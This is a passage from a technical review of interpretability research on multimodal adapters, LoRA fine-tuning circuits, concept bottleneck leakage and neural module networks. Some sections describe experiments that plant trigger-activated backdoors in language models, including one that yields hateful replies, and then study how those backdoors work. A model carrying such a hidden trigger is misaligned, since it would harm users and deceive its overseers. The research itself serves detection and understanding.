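| MMMU-Pro | 42.3% | 56.8% | 39.7% | 56.9% |
| BLINK, one picture | 41.7% | 50.9% | 41.2% | 56.6% |
| BLINK, several pictures | 37.8% | 39.6% | 38.1% | 46.9% |

Lee and colleagues also trained projectors of about the same size for frozen Qwen3 models. Accuracy on MMMU-Pro rose from 31.9% with 4 billion parameters to 45.3% with 14 billion, then levelled off, while accuracy without pictures stayed flat. They infer that the gains come almost entirely from the frozen language model. This is good evidence that the model can use abilities it learned from text to process pictures, but it does not identify the circuits involved.

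The projector's training data contained only single pictures. Lee and colleagues conclude that abilities missing from this data, such as comparing several pictures, do not emerge at any size. Nemotron's gain of 8.8 points on questions about several pictures does not fit this conclusion. GLM-5.2's gain of 1.8 points does, although 44.5% of its answers to these questions were unreadable and the scoring program replaced them with random guesses.

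Further training can sometimes add the missing ability without changing the language model. Training only the projector on 1,000 examples of matching points between two pictures raised GLM-5.2's accuracy on BLINK's version of this task from 26.2% to 56.4%. The frozen encoder and language model could therefore do much of the task once the language model received suitable vectors. It is unclear which of the two compares the pictures. The researchers combined the pictures into one image for this test, so the encoder may have compared them before the language model received anything. The projector cannot have compared them, because it handles each patch separately.

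Lee and colleagues argue that the encoder and projector output fully formed concepts, which the language model only translates into its own vocabulary. They used a "Jacobian lens", which estimates how a state at one layer would affect each word's final score. In a picture of a dog on grass, the lens decoded the dog's patches as "dog" from layer 12 of 78. A linear probe on the projector's output could also separate objects from their background almost perfectly. But telling an object from its background is easier than identifying it, so the probe does not show that the projector's output already contained the full concept "dog".

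### Attention heads that follow a speaker

The clearest evidence that particular components carry over comes from speech. Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, played three audio models recordings of six people speaking in turn and asked what one of the speakers was talking about. The models described the right speaker 6% to 16% of the time, less than the 16.7% expected from guessing.

Das then looked for attention heads that follow the question. For each head, the score is the average over six questions, one per speaker, of

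selectivity = attention to the speaker asked about / attention to all six speakers

Das computed the same score in text-only models, using six written passages instead of speakers. The 100 heads that scored highest in the text model became the candidates in the audio model. Das forced these heads to attend to a chosen speaker and checked whether the model then described that speaker. The last column shows the result for 100 random heads from similar layers.

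| Audio model | Backbone | Heads in both top 100s (expected by chance) | Success with heads chosen on text | Success with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Trained further with audio | 66 (24.5) | 95.0% | 12.5% |
| Ultravox | Frozen | 71 (19.9) | 85.0% | 45.0% |
| SALMONN | Low-rank adapter | 74 (19.5) | 80.8% | 15.0% |

Heads that Das chose without using any audio can therefore control which speaker the audio model describes. In Ultravox, this could be because the weights were unchanged. Das compared Qwen2-Audio, whose weights did change, with a related text model because no text version of its own backbone exists. The overlap between these two models suggests that heads can keep their roles through substantial further training.

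The experiment doesn't show that the heads do this job on their own. Even without the intervention, their attention follows the question, yet the models usually describe the wrong speaker or none at all. The intervention also does more than move attention between speakers. In Ultravox, at a strength where it works almost every time, 83% of the extra attention on the chosen speaker comes from the prompt and from an early token that normally absorbs spare attention.

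The result also doesn't show that the heads work because they are shared with the text model. When Das used only the shared heads, success rates were 97.5%, 95.0% and 77.5% in the three models. Equally large random selections from the audio model's own top 100 heads reached 93.6%, 91.7% and 86.4%. Results for random controls also varied widely. Ten sets of 100 random heads in Ultravox had success rates between 0.7% and 66.3%, all below the 85% for heads chosen on text. All three models ran at reduced numerical precision, which can distort rankings of heads.

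Vision-language models have small sets of heads with similar roles. *Gaze Heads* (2026) found that 100 of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B attend to the part of the picture the model is describing, and that redirecting them changes what it describes. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) identified heads that find the image region a prompt refers to. The same heads were also essential in a second model with the same language backbone but a different encoder, projector and fine-tuning. This finding is more encouraging for circuit mapping than Bektursun's result, in which newly trained interfaces seemed to rely on different heads in the same frozen layers. Bektursun used only six layers and inputs unlike anything in pretraining, which may explain the difference.

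### One linear layer for speech

The simplest possible adapter is a single matrix. Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026), in *Are All Models Multimodal?*, connected frozen speech encoders to frozen language models with

input vector = norm(norm(h) W + b)

where h is the encoder's vector for one moment of audio, norm adjusts a vector's scale, and training sets W, b and the scaling. From the encoder of OpenAI's Whisper-Small into Gemma 3 4B, this adapter got 2.98% of words wrong on clean recordings, compared with 4.05% for Whisper's own decoder. Gemma 3 had seen images in training, but that was not necessary, since the text-only Gemma 2 2B reached 3.24%.

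The adapter maps speech to vectors that are far from the model's word vectors. The median similarity between a speech vector and its nearest word vector was 0.11 to 0.14, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 between a word vector and its nearest neighbour. The frozen layers can therefore transcribe speech without the adapter first converting it into word vectors. The study did not trace which heads or MLPs do this.

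Kielian and colleagues then tried to move a finished adapter from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 with a second linear map. The table shows word error rates for the Whisper adapter, which can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. Moonshine is another speech encoder.

| What the researchers fitted the map on | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Word vectors of the two models | 264% |
| Written transcripts | 375% |
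| The Moonshine adapter's outputs | 67% |
| The Whisper adapter's outputs | 3.2% |
| Both adapters' outputs | 3.1% |

A map that works for words fails for speech, so we can infer little from how the language models handle text about how they receive audio. The successful maps are also weak evidence that the two models' input spaces are related. Kielian and colleagues point out that such a map is trained on the same recordings and with the same error signal as an adapter trained directly for Gemma 3, so it may be learning the task from scratch.

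In another experiment, the researchers replaced Gemma 3's vectors for the tokens it shares with Qwen3-4B with vectors converted from Qwen, using two kinds of linear map. These tokens are about a third of Gemma's vocabulary but make up most of the test text. Both maps placed about 98% of held-out words closest to the right counterpart. With an ordinary least-squares map, Gemma 3 scored 77.5% on a common-sense test, almost as high as the original 78.7%. With a map that could only rotate the vectors, it scored 53.9% after the same rescaling, where guessing gives 50%. The similarity measures in the vision studies have the same limitation, since an image vector can be closest to the right word even if the circuits for that word can't use it.

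## What does fine-tuning with low-rank adapters do to circuits?

SALMONN, one of the audio models in Das's experiment, has a language backbone that its developers changed only through low-rank adapters (LoRA). Attention heads selected using text could still control which speaker the model described, so at least some heads had kept their roles. Developers mostly use LoRA to teach text models new tasks or behaviour, which lets researchers easily compare the circuits they find in the same model before and after fine-tuning.

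### What the low-rank constraint limits

LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains an addition to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B is m by r and A is r by n. The rank r is small, and α is a constant that scales the addition. A starts at random values and B at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning. Training W directly would adjust mn numbers, while LoRA adjusts r(m + n). For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and r = 8, LoRA adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4%.

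Given an input x, the adapter computes the r numbers in Ax, which are its units, and uses them to weight the r columns of B. The output of the adapted matrix can therefore change in at most r directions, but the resulting changes in the rest of the model can span more. For example, if a rank-1 adapter on a head's query matrix makes the head attend to a different word, the frozen value matrix copies that word's content instead. In a head with 128 dimensions, this content can vary in 128 directions. Prasanth K (2026) likewise notes in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* that the effect of a rank-r adapter on the residual stream may span substantially more than r directions.

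An adapter might add a self-contained part, in which case researchers could work out the new behaviour from the adapter alone. Or it might change how the frozen components interact, in which case they could understand the adapter only by also studying the circuits it modifies.

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) give evidence that part of a low-rank adapter can be interpreted. They trained a rank-1 adapter to improve the reasoning of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. It recovered 73–90% of the performance of full fine-tuning with about 0.03% as many trainable weights. Some adapter units each responded to a single recognizable kind of content in the model's reasoning. But steering the model along the adapter's directions had noticeable effects only at more than 50 times their normal strength, when the model mostly began to backtrack and write "Wait".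 The units therefore track parts of the reasoning, but it is unclear whether they cause them.

### Which connections change

The evidence for changed interactions comes from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. They used LoRA to fine-tune Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of math problem that it initially did poorly on. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, rank-32 LoRA raised accuracy from 18.3% to 80.5%, compared with 79.2% for full fine-tuning.

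Before training and at ten checkpoints, the researchers scored every connection with an approximation of patching and kept the top 5% as the circuit. On most tasks this circuit captured over 80% of the model's performance. They then measured

change rate = average number of nodes (or edges) that change between checkpoints / number in the initial circuit

Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, and the early layers changed little. The pattern was the same with full fine-tuning, with two other adapter methods and in two larger models. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires existing components.

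The measure is biased toward that conclusion, because a node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. A component that loses nine of its ten connections counts as nine changed edges and no changed node. Repeated searches on an unchanged model can also return different edges, and the change rate doesn't subtract this noise. With both low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning, circuits change quickly at first and settle as accuracy improves, but this does not show that the two methods produce the same connections.

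A second experiment gives better evidence that the changed edges matter. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained new adapters with rank 32 in the five layers where edges had changed most and rank 8 elsewhere. The model continued number sequences with 92.2% accuracy, compared with 81.7% when they gave the higher rank to five random layers. The edge changes seem to show where extra training capacity helps, but researchers have to fine-tune the model once to find them.

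### New directions in the weights

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) had already found a structural difference between the two methods. It used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into simple operations that each map one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. In LLaMA2-7B, full fine-tuning left the strongest directions almost unchanged, while LoRA added strong new ones, called intruder dimensions, that resembled none of the originals. These appeared at ranks up to 256 but not at rank 2,048 in a model trained on mathematics.

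When Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened these intruder directions, performance on the new task barely fell, while the model became much better at predicting the kind of text it had originally learned from. The intruders therefore contribute more to forgetting than to the new skill, and a researcher who studied only these most conspicuous changes in the weights could miss the mechanism behind the skill.

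LoRA does not always produce intruders either. With rank-256 adapters, Xie and Alanwar (*The Intruder Threshold*, 2026) found intruders in 91% of the layers they examined in Mistral 7B and in none in OLMo-2 7B. They derived a threshold for each layer from the strengths of the directions in its original weights. An intruder should appear when the adapter's strongest direction exceeds this threshold. When they used the threshold to rank layers, a random layer with intruders ranked above a random layer without them 89% of the time on average. Full fine-tuning spreads its change over so many directions that none of them reaches the threshold.

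Circuits can change in similar ways despite these differences in the weights. The circuit study measures which components influence one another, and weight changes with different structures can affect that influence in the same way.

### An adapter that adds one constant vector

The simplest thing an adapter could do is add the same vector v for every input:

W′x ≈ Wx + v

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes adapters that come close to this. The paper studies fine-tuning that generalizes in surprising ways. For example, a model that learns to choose the risky option in many invented situations may later describe itself as risk-seeking, even though no training example labels an option as risky.

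One study trained rank-64 adapters on a single MLP matrix of Gemma 3 12B and recorded the vectors that an adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated text about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of the 780 pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the vectors lay nearly along a single line, although a rank-64 adapter can use 64 dimensions. One fixed vector extracted from the adapter reproduced part of the generalization from fine-tuning when added to the original model. Vectors trained directly, without an adapter, worked at least as well as the adapters on every task but one.

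This mechanism is unusually simple because the added part does not need to compute anything about the input. Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that the model already represents concepts such as caution and has circuits that use them, so adding a constant vector that points towards a concept affects many behaviours at once. In the model trained to make safe choices, the words closest to the vector included "cautious" and "lowering". A researcher can interpret such a vector, but explaining the behaviour still requires understanding the frozen circuits that respond to it.

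The account is weaker for other tasks. In two of them, the model had to work out which function or city a codename stood for. The trained vectors were added only at the codename, so they did not apply to every input. The directions extracted from the adapters had no readable meaning in these tasks, and retraining a vector with a new random seed produced a quite different one. Adapters on all layers barely generalized on either task, so the finding concerns adapters on a single well-chosen layer.

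The remaining task was a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. A single vector, added at the last token of every prompt, made the model choose the risky option when the trigger was present and the safe one otherwise, almost perfectly on new prompts. Since the vector is the same for every prompt, the conditional behaviour must come from the frozen model. The backdoor stopped working when the researchers restored the original queries in all layers, which suggests that the vector changes the queries so that the last position attends to the trigger. The adapter's contribution is easy to separate here, but most of the mechanism lies outside it. Neither the vectors nor the adapters enabled the model to report that it had a backdoor, so this task does not show whether a constant vector can produce that kind of generalization.

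### Where an adapter takes effect

Most adapters cover many layers. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) trained rank-8 adapters on the query, key and value matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, using four datasets. They disrupted the attention or MLP output of one layer at a time and measured the change in the probability of the model's preferred token. MLPs accounted for 58.4% of the total effect and attention for 41.6%, although no MLP had an adapter. When they switched off the adapters on one type of matrix at a time, the value matrices accounted for about 46% of the attention effect, and the query and key matrices for about 27% each.

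These figures fit the idea that frozen MLPs pass on and transform a small change in attention. But disrupting an MLP also removes the work it did before fine-tuning, so 58.4% is not the MLPs' share of what the adapter changed. Zuo and colleagues also found that layer scores in frozen models correlated strongly with the scores after fine-tuning (0.63 to 0.89). In a better test, they replaced one block's output in the adapted model with its output when the adapters were off, and they report that the MLPs again carried part of the effect.

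The seven most important layers differed between datasets. Pairs of sets overlapped by 39.5% on average, measured as shared layers divided by all layers in either set. The first three layers were in every set. If the other four had been chosen at random, the expected overlap would still have been about 37%, so the results show little sign of shared important layers beyond the early ones, which all later layers depend on.

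The position of the trained weights may be partly arbitrary. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) trained a small number of the entries in B, chosen at random or for their strong, consistent error signals. Under supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, the choice hardly mattered. Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 61.6% on seven benchmarks with random entries and 61.9% with entries chosen by error signal, up from 53.0%.

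In reinforcement learning, by contrast, which rewards the model for good answers, the choice of entries mattered a great deal. On school mathematics problems, the same model went from 9.5% to 9.8% with 10,000 random entries and to 64.2% with 10,000 chosen ones. The error signals pointed in almost unrelated directions from step to step, so most entries made little net progress. Under supervised fine-tuning, many subsets of weights can learn the same task, so where an adapter changed a model may be a poor guide to where the model performs the task.

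### Adapter units with a fixed meaning

Even when researchers know where an adapter acts, they cannot simply read its units one by one. For any invertible r-by-r matrix M,

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

so two adapters with different units can do exactly the same thing. With two units, for instance, one could replace u₁ and u₂ by u₁ + u₂ and u₁ − u₂ and adjust B to compensate. Rank-1 adapters avoid this ambiguity, but then a single unit has to carry everything that the adapter learns at that matrix.

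Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, make the units sparse instead:

change in output = (α/r) B TopK(ReLU(Ax))

ReLU sets negative units to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. With either one, mixing the units would change the result, so each unit has a definite condition for becoming active and a definite output direction.

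They tested this on a backdoor. They took 10,000 ordinary instructions and added 500 copies with a trigger tag and a hateful reply, then trained adapters on one, nine or all layers of three models with up to 7 billion parameters. A set of adapter units counted as a circuit if, on 1,000 prompts with the trigger, removing the set eliminated the backdoor completely and keeping only that set preserved it. The table gives the size of the smallest circuit they found, as a share of all adapter units (median of five training runs).

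| Model and adapted layers | Ordinary LoRA | TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, one layer | 89.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, nine layers | 69.4% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, all layers | 41.2% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one layer | 96.9% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine layers | 90.7% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all layers | 58.3% | 9.7% |

Random sets of the same size served as a control. Removing a random set from the sparse adapters typically left the backdoor intact in every row except Qwen2.5-1.5B with one layer. Removing one from the ordinary adapters typically eliminated the backdoor in every row except Gemma 2 2B with all layers. In sparse adapters that covered several layers, removing the circuit barely changed the model's ability to follow instructions.

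The units of an ordinary adapter are an arbitrary mixture, so a backdoor that lies along a single direction could involve all of them, and rewriting the same adapter with a different M could change the size of its circuit. The comparison therefore does not show that the mechanism in an ordinary adapter is diffuse. TopKLoRA has the advantage of fixed units, which make the size of a circuit measured in them meaningful.

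Masiak and colleagues also checked their search against a known answer by letting the triggered examples change only a reserved set of units. When they reserved 8 of the 64 units at each matrix, a median of 98% of the circuit lay in the reserved set, compared with 12.5% by chance. When they reserved two, the median was 39%, compared with 3.1% by chance. Removing the reserved units always eliminated the backdoor. Keeping only those units preserved it in two of eleven models, although a smaller circuit drawn entirely from them passed both tests in all eleven. Some reserved units apparently suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is missing. Several different sets of units can also produce the same backdoor.

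The method requires the developer to choose a sparse adapter before training. The search requires the researcher to know the trigger, so it cannot by itself detect a hidden behaviour. The circuits contain only adapter units, and Masiak and colleagues did not interpret those units individually or trace the frozen components through which they act.

### When a circuit map goes out of date

Some developers first locate the circuit for a task and then train only its components, hoping to limit side effects. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested whether a circuit found before fine-tuning is a good guide to what training will need. They trained all the weights of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, without adapters, and searched for circuits throughout. They measured movement as

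circuit distance = sum over all edges of |effect now − effect before training|

where an edge's effect is how much the output changes when the researchers patch it. Circuits moved substantially even for tasks that the models already did well, such as choosing the right gendered pronoun. Attention components moved more than MLPs. Part of that difference may be noise, because attention circuits also varied more between random samples of the data at the same point in training.

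The researchers then trained only 800 of Mistral's weight matrices on arithmetic while trying to preserve its performance on general questions. Choosing the 800 from the circuit found before training worked no better than choosing them at random with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. Both worked better than training everything, so the benefit seems to come from training fewer weights. Choosing the matrices from a circuit found after ordinary fine-tuning worked clearly better. This suggests that the original circuit omitted components the model would later need, though the method is impractical because it requires completing the training first.

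The results were slightly better for removing knowledge, which depends more on MLPs. A model trained to forget hazardous biology got 73.6% of the test questions wrong when the researchers used the original circuit, compared with 71.6% for random matrices. Chen and colleagues call the apparent success of old maps on such tasks an illusion because, in their view, MLP circuits change so slowly that an outdated map still happens to match much of the later circuit. A difference of two percentage points is weak evidence for that explanation.

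Chen and colleagues did not test LoRA. Freezing W does not keep an old circuit map valid, because while the adapter is active, the same frozen heads can receive different inputs and pass their outputs to components that use them differently. Removing the adapter restores the old circuit.

### From left-to-right prediction to diffusion

Changing the training objective can move a mechanism much further. Kong and colleagues, whose comparison of Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-7B introduced the idea of a diffuse mechanism, also compared Llama 2 7B with its diffusion version, DiffuLLaMA. Unlike the originals, the diffusion models can use text on both sides of a missing word.

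For each task, they selected examples that both models in a pair got right and compared the 1,000 highest-scoring connections. They summarized depth as the average layer number, weighted by the scores of the components in each layer. The table gives approximate numbers of shared connections, converted from the paper's overlap scores.

| Task | Qwen and Dream: shared | Qwen → Dream: average layer | Llama and DiffuLLaMA: shared | Llama → DiffuLLaMA: average layer |
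|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 324 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 162 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Choosing a later year | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 102 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling in a missing phrase | 367 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, so each step depends on the final result. On this task and phrase filling, the influential connections moved to much earlier layers in both pairs. Dream was also about twice as accurate as Qwen on Countdown (47.7% against 23.6%). The first two tasks need only the preceding text, and their connections moved less. The number of shared connections does not follow this pattern, since Qwen and Dream share more connections on phrase filling than on indirect object identification.

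Ablation supports the view that the shared connections still matter. On indirect object identification, removing the connections that Qwen and Dream share reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of unshared connections left it at 92.4%. On Countdown, removing the early-layer structures did much more damage than removing random or late ones.

The conversion changed the objective, the training data and the way the model generates text, so Kong and colleagues do not attribute the shift to the objective alone. Training Qwen further on Dream's data with Qwen's original objective would show how much of the shift comes from additional training.

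## Do separately built modules do the jobs they are named for?

A circuit map can go out of date because nothing in an ordinary transformer ties a component to one job. In a modular pipeline, developers assign each module a job in advance. In a medical system, for example, one module might report whether an x-ray shows bone spurs, and another might grade the disease using only such reports. A researcher studying how the system detects bone spurs then knows which module to examine. But that module is named for the job its developers intended, and training may have given it a different one.

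### A model with a named middle step

Concept bottleneck models are the simplest case. They have the form

input → concept scores → answer

A concept detector gives each concept a score, and an answer head predicts the answer from the scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this design on two tasks. One was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical findings. The other was to identify 200 bird species using 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings are black. They compared three training arrangements:

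| Arrangement | Concept detector | Answer head |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Learns from concept labels | Learns separately, from the true concept labels |
| Sequential | Learns from concept labels, then stays frozen | Learns afterwards, from the detector's scores |
| Joint | Learns from concept labels and from errors in the answer | Learns at the same time, from the detector's scores |

Joint training minimizes

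loss = answer error + λ × concept error

where λ sets how much the concept labels count. With λ = 0, the middle layer can hold anything, and the model is an ordinary end-to-end network.

The table below gives the results. The x-ray column shows the root-mean-square error on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Training | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird attributes | X-ray grading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
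| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| End-to-end, no concepts | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

Adding the named step did not reduce accuracy on x-rays. On birds, joint training recovered most of the accuracy that the other two arrangements lost, although its detector was hardly better than theirs at recognizing attributes. Some of the gain may therefore have come from information other than the attributes.

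Koh and colleagues also replaced the models' concept scores with the true values. Correcting two of the ten x-ray findings reduced the grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, which makes sense because its answer head had learned from true values. But a joint model trained with λ = 0.01 did slightly worse with the true findings than with its own scores, because its answer head had learned to rely on scores that did not represent the findings they were named for.

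### What a concept score can carry

With a cut-off of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both mean that a concept is present, but the answer head receives the exact scores. If the detector tends to give "black wings" a score of 0.99 for crows and 0.51 for another black-winged species, the head can use that difference to distinguish the two species, even though both have black wings. Researchers call this concept leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because the team helps it predict "male".

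Joint training directly rewards leakage because the error signal from the answer reaches the detector. In an early test with one concept at a time, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that joint models made far fewer errors than a predictor given the true concept. Independent and sequential models did about as well as that predictor.

Sequential training does not reward a concept detector for leaking extra information, but leakage can still occur. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a detector for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. The correct label was always no, so the labels carried no information. They then froze the detector and trained a head to predict from its scores whether each digit was odd or even. The head was right 69% of the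 time, where guessing would give 50%. A score reflects how close an image is to the detector's boundary between yes and no, and that distance varies with the digit's shape.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was yes if at least two of three concepts were true, but the model had labels for only two of them. A network given the true labels of those two ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 87.5% of the time. A jointly trained bottleneck with the same two concepts did so 99.9% of the time, so its concept scores must have carried information about the third.

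### How leakage depends on training

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage for each concept as

leakage = (information in the score about the answer − information in the true label about the answer) / total uncertainty about the answer

and count negative values as zero. A leakage of 0.05 means that the score removes an extra 5% of the uncertainty about the answer. The measure was close to zero for independently trained models that round their scores to 0 or 1. Such a head has learned only from true labels, so it cannot have learned to decode anything else from the detector.

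In joint models, leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero. At very high λ, some models failed to learn the task or leaked more again. Models that passed on unbounded scores (logits) leaked more than models that passed on probabilities, because logits can carry more extra information. Removing concepts that the task needed raised leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear answer head when the answer depended nonlinearly on the concepts raised leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons, because the detector did part of the head's computation.

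These problems can exist even in a model with perfect accuracy. On a synthetic image task, Parisini and colleagues compared two joint models that both got every concept and every answer right. Replacing the concept scores with the true concept values did not change accuracy in the model with λ = 0.1, but reduced it from 100% to about 33% in the model with λ = 0.01. The second model's scores were all on the correct side of the cut-off, but its head depended on their exact values.

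A more direct test of whether a detector does its named job is to connect it to another model's answer head. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) did this in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, using joint models trained from different random seeds. Their synthetic task had ten concepts, such as "red" and "circle", and five possible answers.

| λ | Accuracy with own head | Accuracy with another model's head | Correct concepts |
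|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

Guessing would get 20% of the answers and about half of the concepts right. With weak concept supervision, each detector and its head had come to use an encoding specific to that pair. Training one detector with five heads at once, and hiding a random fifth of the scores from each head, makes such an encoding harder to maintain. At λ = 0.1, this raised accuracy after a swap to only 48.6%.

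For birds with λ = 1, swapping lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. That is good evidence against private codes, but it does not show that the detectors respond to the named body parts. The bird labels follow Koh and colleagues, who gave every bird of a species the same attributes. A detector could therefore identify the species and output its usual attributes, and its scores would still work with another model's head. The average also does not show how much detectors disagreed on individual pictures. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, five detectors gave "grey legs" scores of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and the model identified the bird as a shiny cowbird.

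Newer designs often avoid human labeling by using a pretrained image-and-text model to score how well each concept's name fits a picture. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested one such design by shuffling these scores, which should reduce accuracy to chance if the model relies on what its concepts mean. The model leaked strongly because its head could recover the answer from the continuous scores regardless of what the concepts meant. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage.

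Names for training arrangements can also overstate what the arrangements achieve. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 73.75% accuracy on birds under sequential training, which it calls a "zero-leakage protocol". If the scores are continuous, the experiment with the missing 4s and 5s shows that this name is too strong.

A low leakage score is also not enough to show that a model predicts the answer from its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard bottleneck scored 0.052 and an energy-based design scored only 0.002. The energy-based model scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts. Its concept scores may be accurate, but they do not help explain the answer.

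### Is some leakage useful?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Real lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so a model that uses only those concepts will be inaccurate. With only 22 of the 112 bird attributes, an independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A hybrid model with the same 22 attributes and 500 unlabelled units identified 73.3%.

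Earlier hybrid models often ignored corrections to their concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga prevented this by adding a loss term that penalizes wrong answers after every concept has been set to its true value. The hybrid model then improved when corrected, and it seemed to use the concepts in the same way as the independent model. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five units with the largest weights in the answer head. The lists for the hybrid and independent models shared 4.3 units on average, compared with 4.5 for two independent models and 2.0 for a hybrid trained without the extra term.

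This comparison probably understates the role of the unlabelled units, because a list of the top five leaves out the combined effect of hundreds of small weights. A search that tests one head at a time misses a diffuse mechanism for the same reason. The hybrid's 26-percentage-point advantage presumably comes largely from the unlabelled units. Ablating all 500 together would show how many answers depend on them.

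Parisini and colleagues differ from Espinosa Zarlenga mainly on whether a model that depends on information outside its named concepts is acceptable in high-stakes settings. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the model's score for tumour grade also contains signs of spread, a doctor who corrects the grade changes those signs too. Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of benign leakage excludes this case, because it requires the extra information to be separate from the part that a correction changes.

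They also differ on how much a successful correction proves. Parisini and colleagues found that concept embedding models, which represent each concept with vectors instead of a single score, can respond well to corrections while leaking heavily. Developers train these models with simulated corrections, which select the vector for a concept's true value. On two of five datasets, that vector carried more information about the answer than the other vector. In such cases, a correction can improve the answer partly because it selects the more informative vector, regardless of what the concept means.

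### Modules that do each other's work

Neural module networks have several named steps. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the network runs a small program:

count(find[dogs]) = count(filter[black](find[dogs]))

The "find" module should select every dog in the picture, and the "filter" module should keep the black ones. The program then checks whether the two counts match. Developers usually trained all the modules together on the final true-or-false answer.

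In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) checked whether the modules did these jobs. They gave the networks the correct programs and marked by hand what each module should select in 536 examples. The agreement score in the table is 1 when a module selects exactly the right objects. The best possible score was 0.89, because the modules could choose only from boxes that an object detector had proposed.

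| Counting module | Other changes | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the image features | – | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Adds up the probabilities from earlier modules | – | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Adds them up, allowing for overlapping boxes | – | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Same | "Find" and "filter" pretrained on their own jobs | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Same | Pretrained, and each module sees only its own words | 68.7% | 0.47 |

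The most accurate network had the least meaningful modules. Its counting module had access to the image and could locate the objects itself, so training put little pressure on the "find" module to locate them. In one example, "find" gave meaningless probabilities for most of the boxes, but the network still produced the correct count of three.

Information also bypassed the modules through the word vectors, because a language encoder mixes information from the rest of the sentence into each word's vector. In one case, "find[llamas]" selected none of the llamas in a picture, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and these llamas were not eating. With only the word "llamas" as input, the module selected them.

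Making the modules do their jobs did not always reduce performance. In a version that answered questions about written passages, training some modules on their intended outputs made the modules more accurate and slightly improved the answers. This extra supervision also helped a great deal on new kinds of question. After training on questions about maximums and "greater than", the network scored 78.3 on questions about minimums and "less than" with the supervision, compared with 32.3 without it. The image networks showed no such benefit, and the one whose modules did their jobs least well tended to generalize best.

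In later systems, a language model often writes the program, which calls tools that developers trained beforehand, such as an object detector. The error signal from the final answer never reaches these tools, so it cannot train the counting step to find dogs. The tools can still make mistakes, but their developers can test each one on its own job.

### Does a modular architecture lead to specialization?

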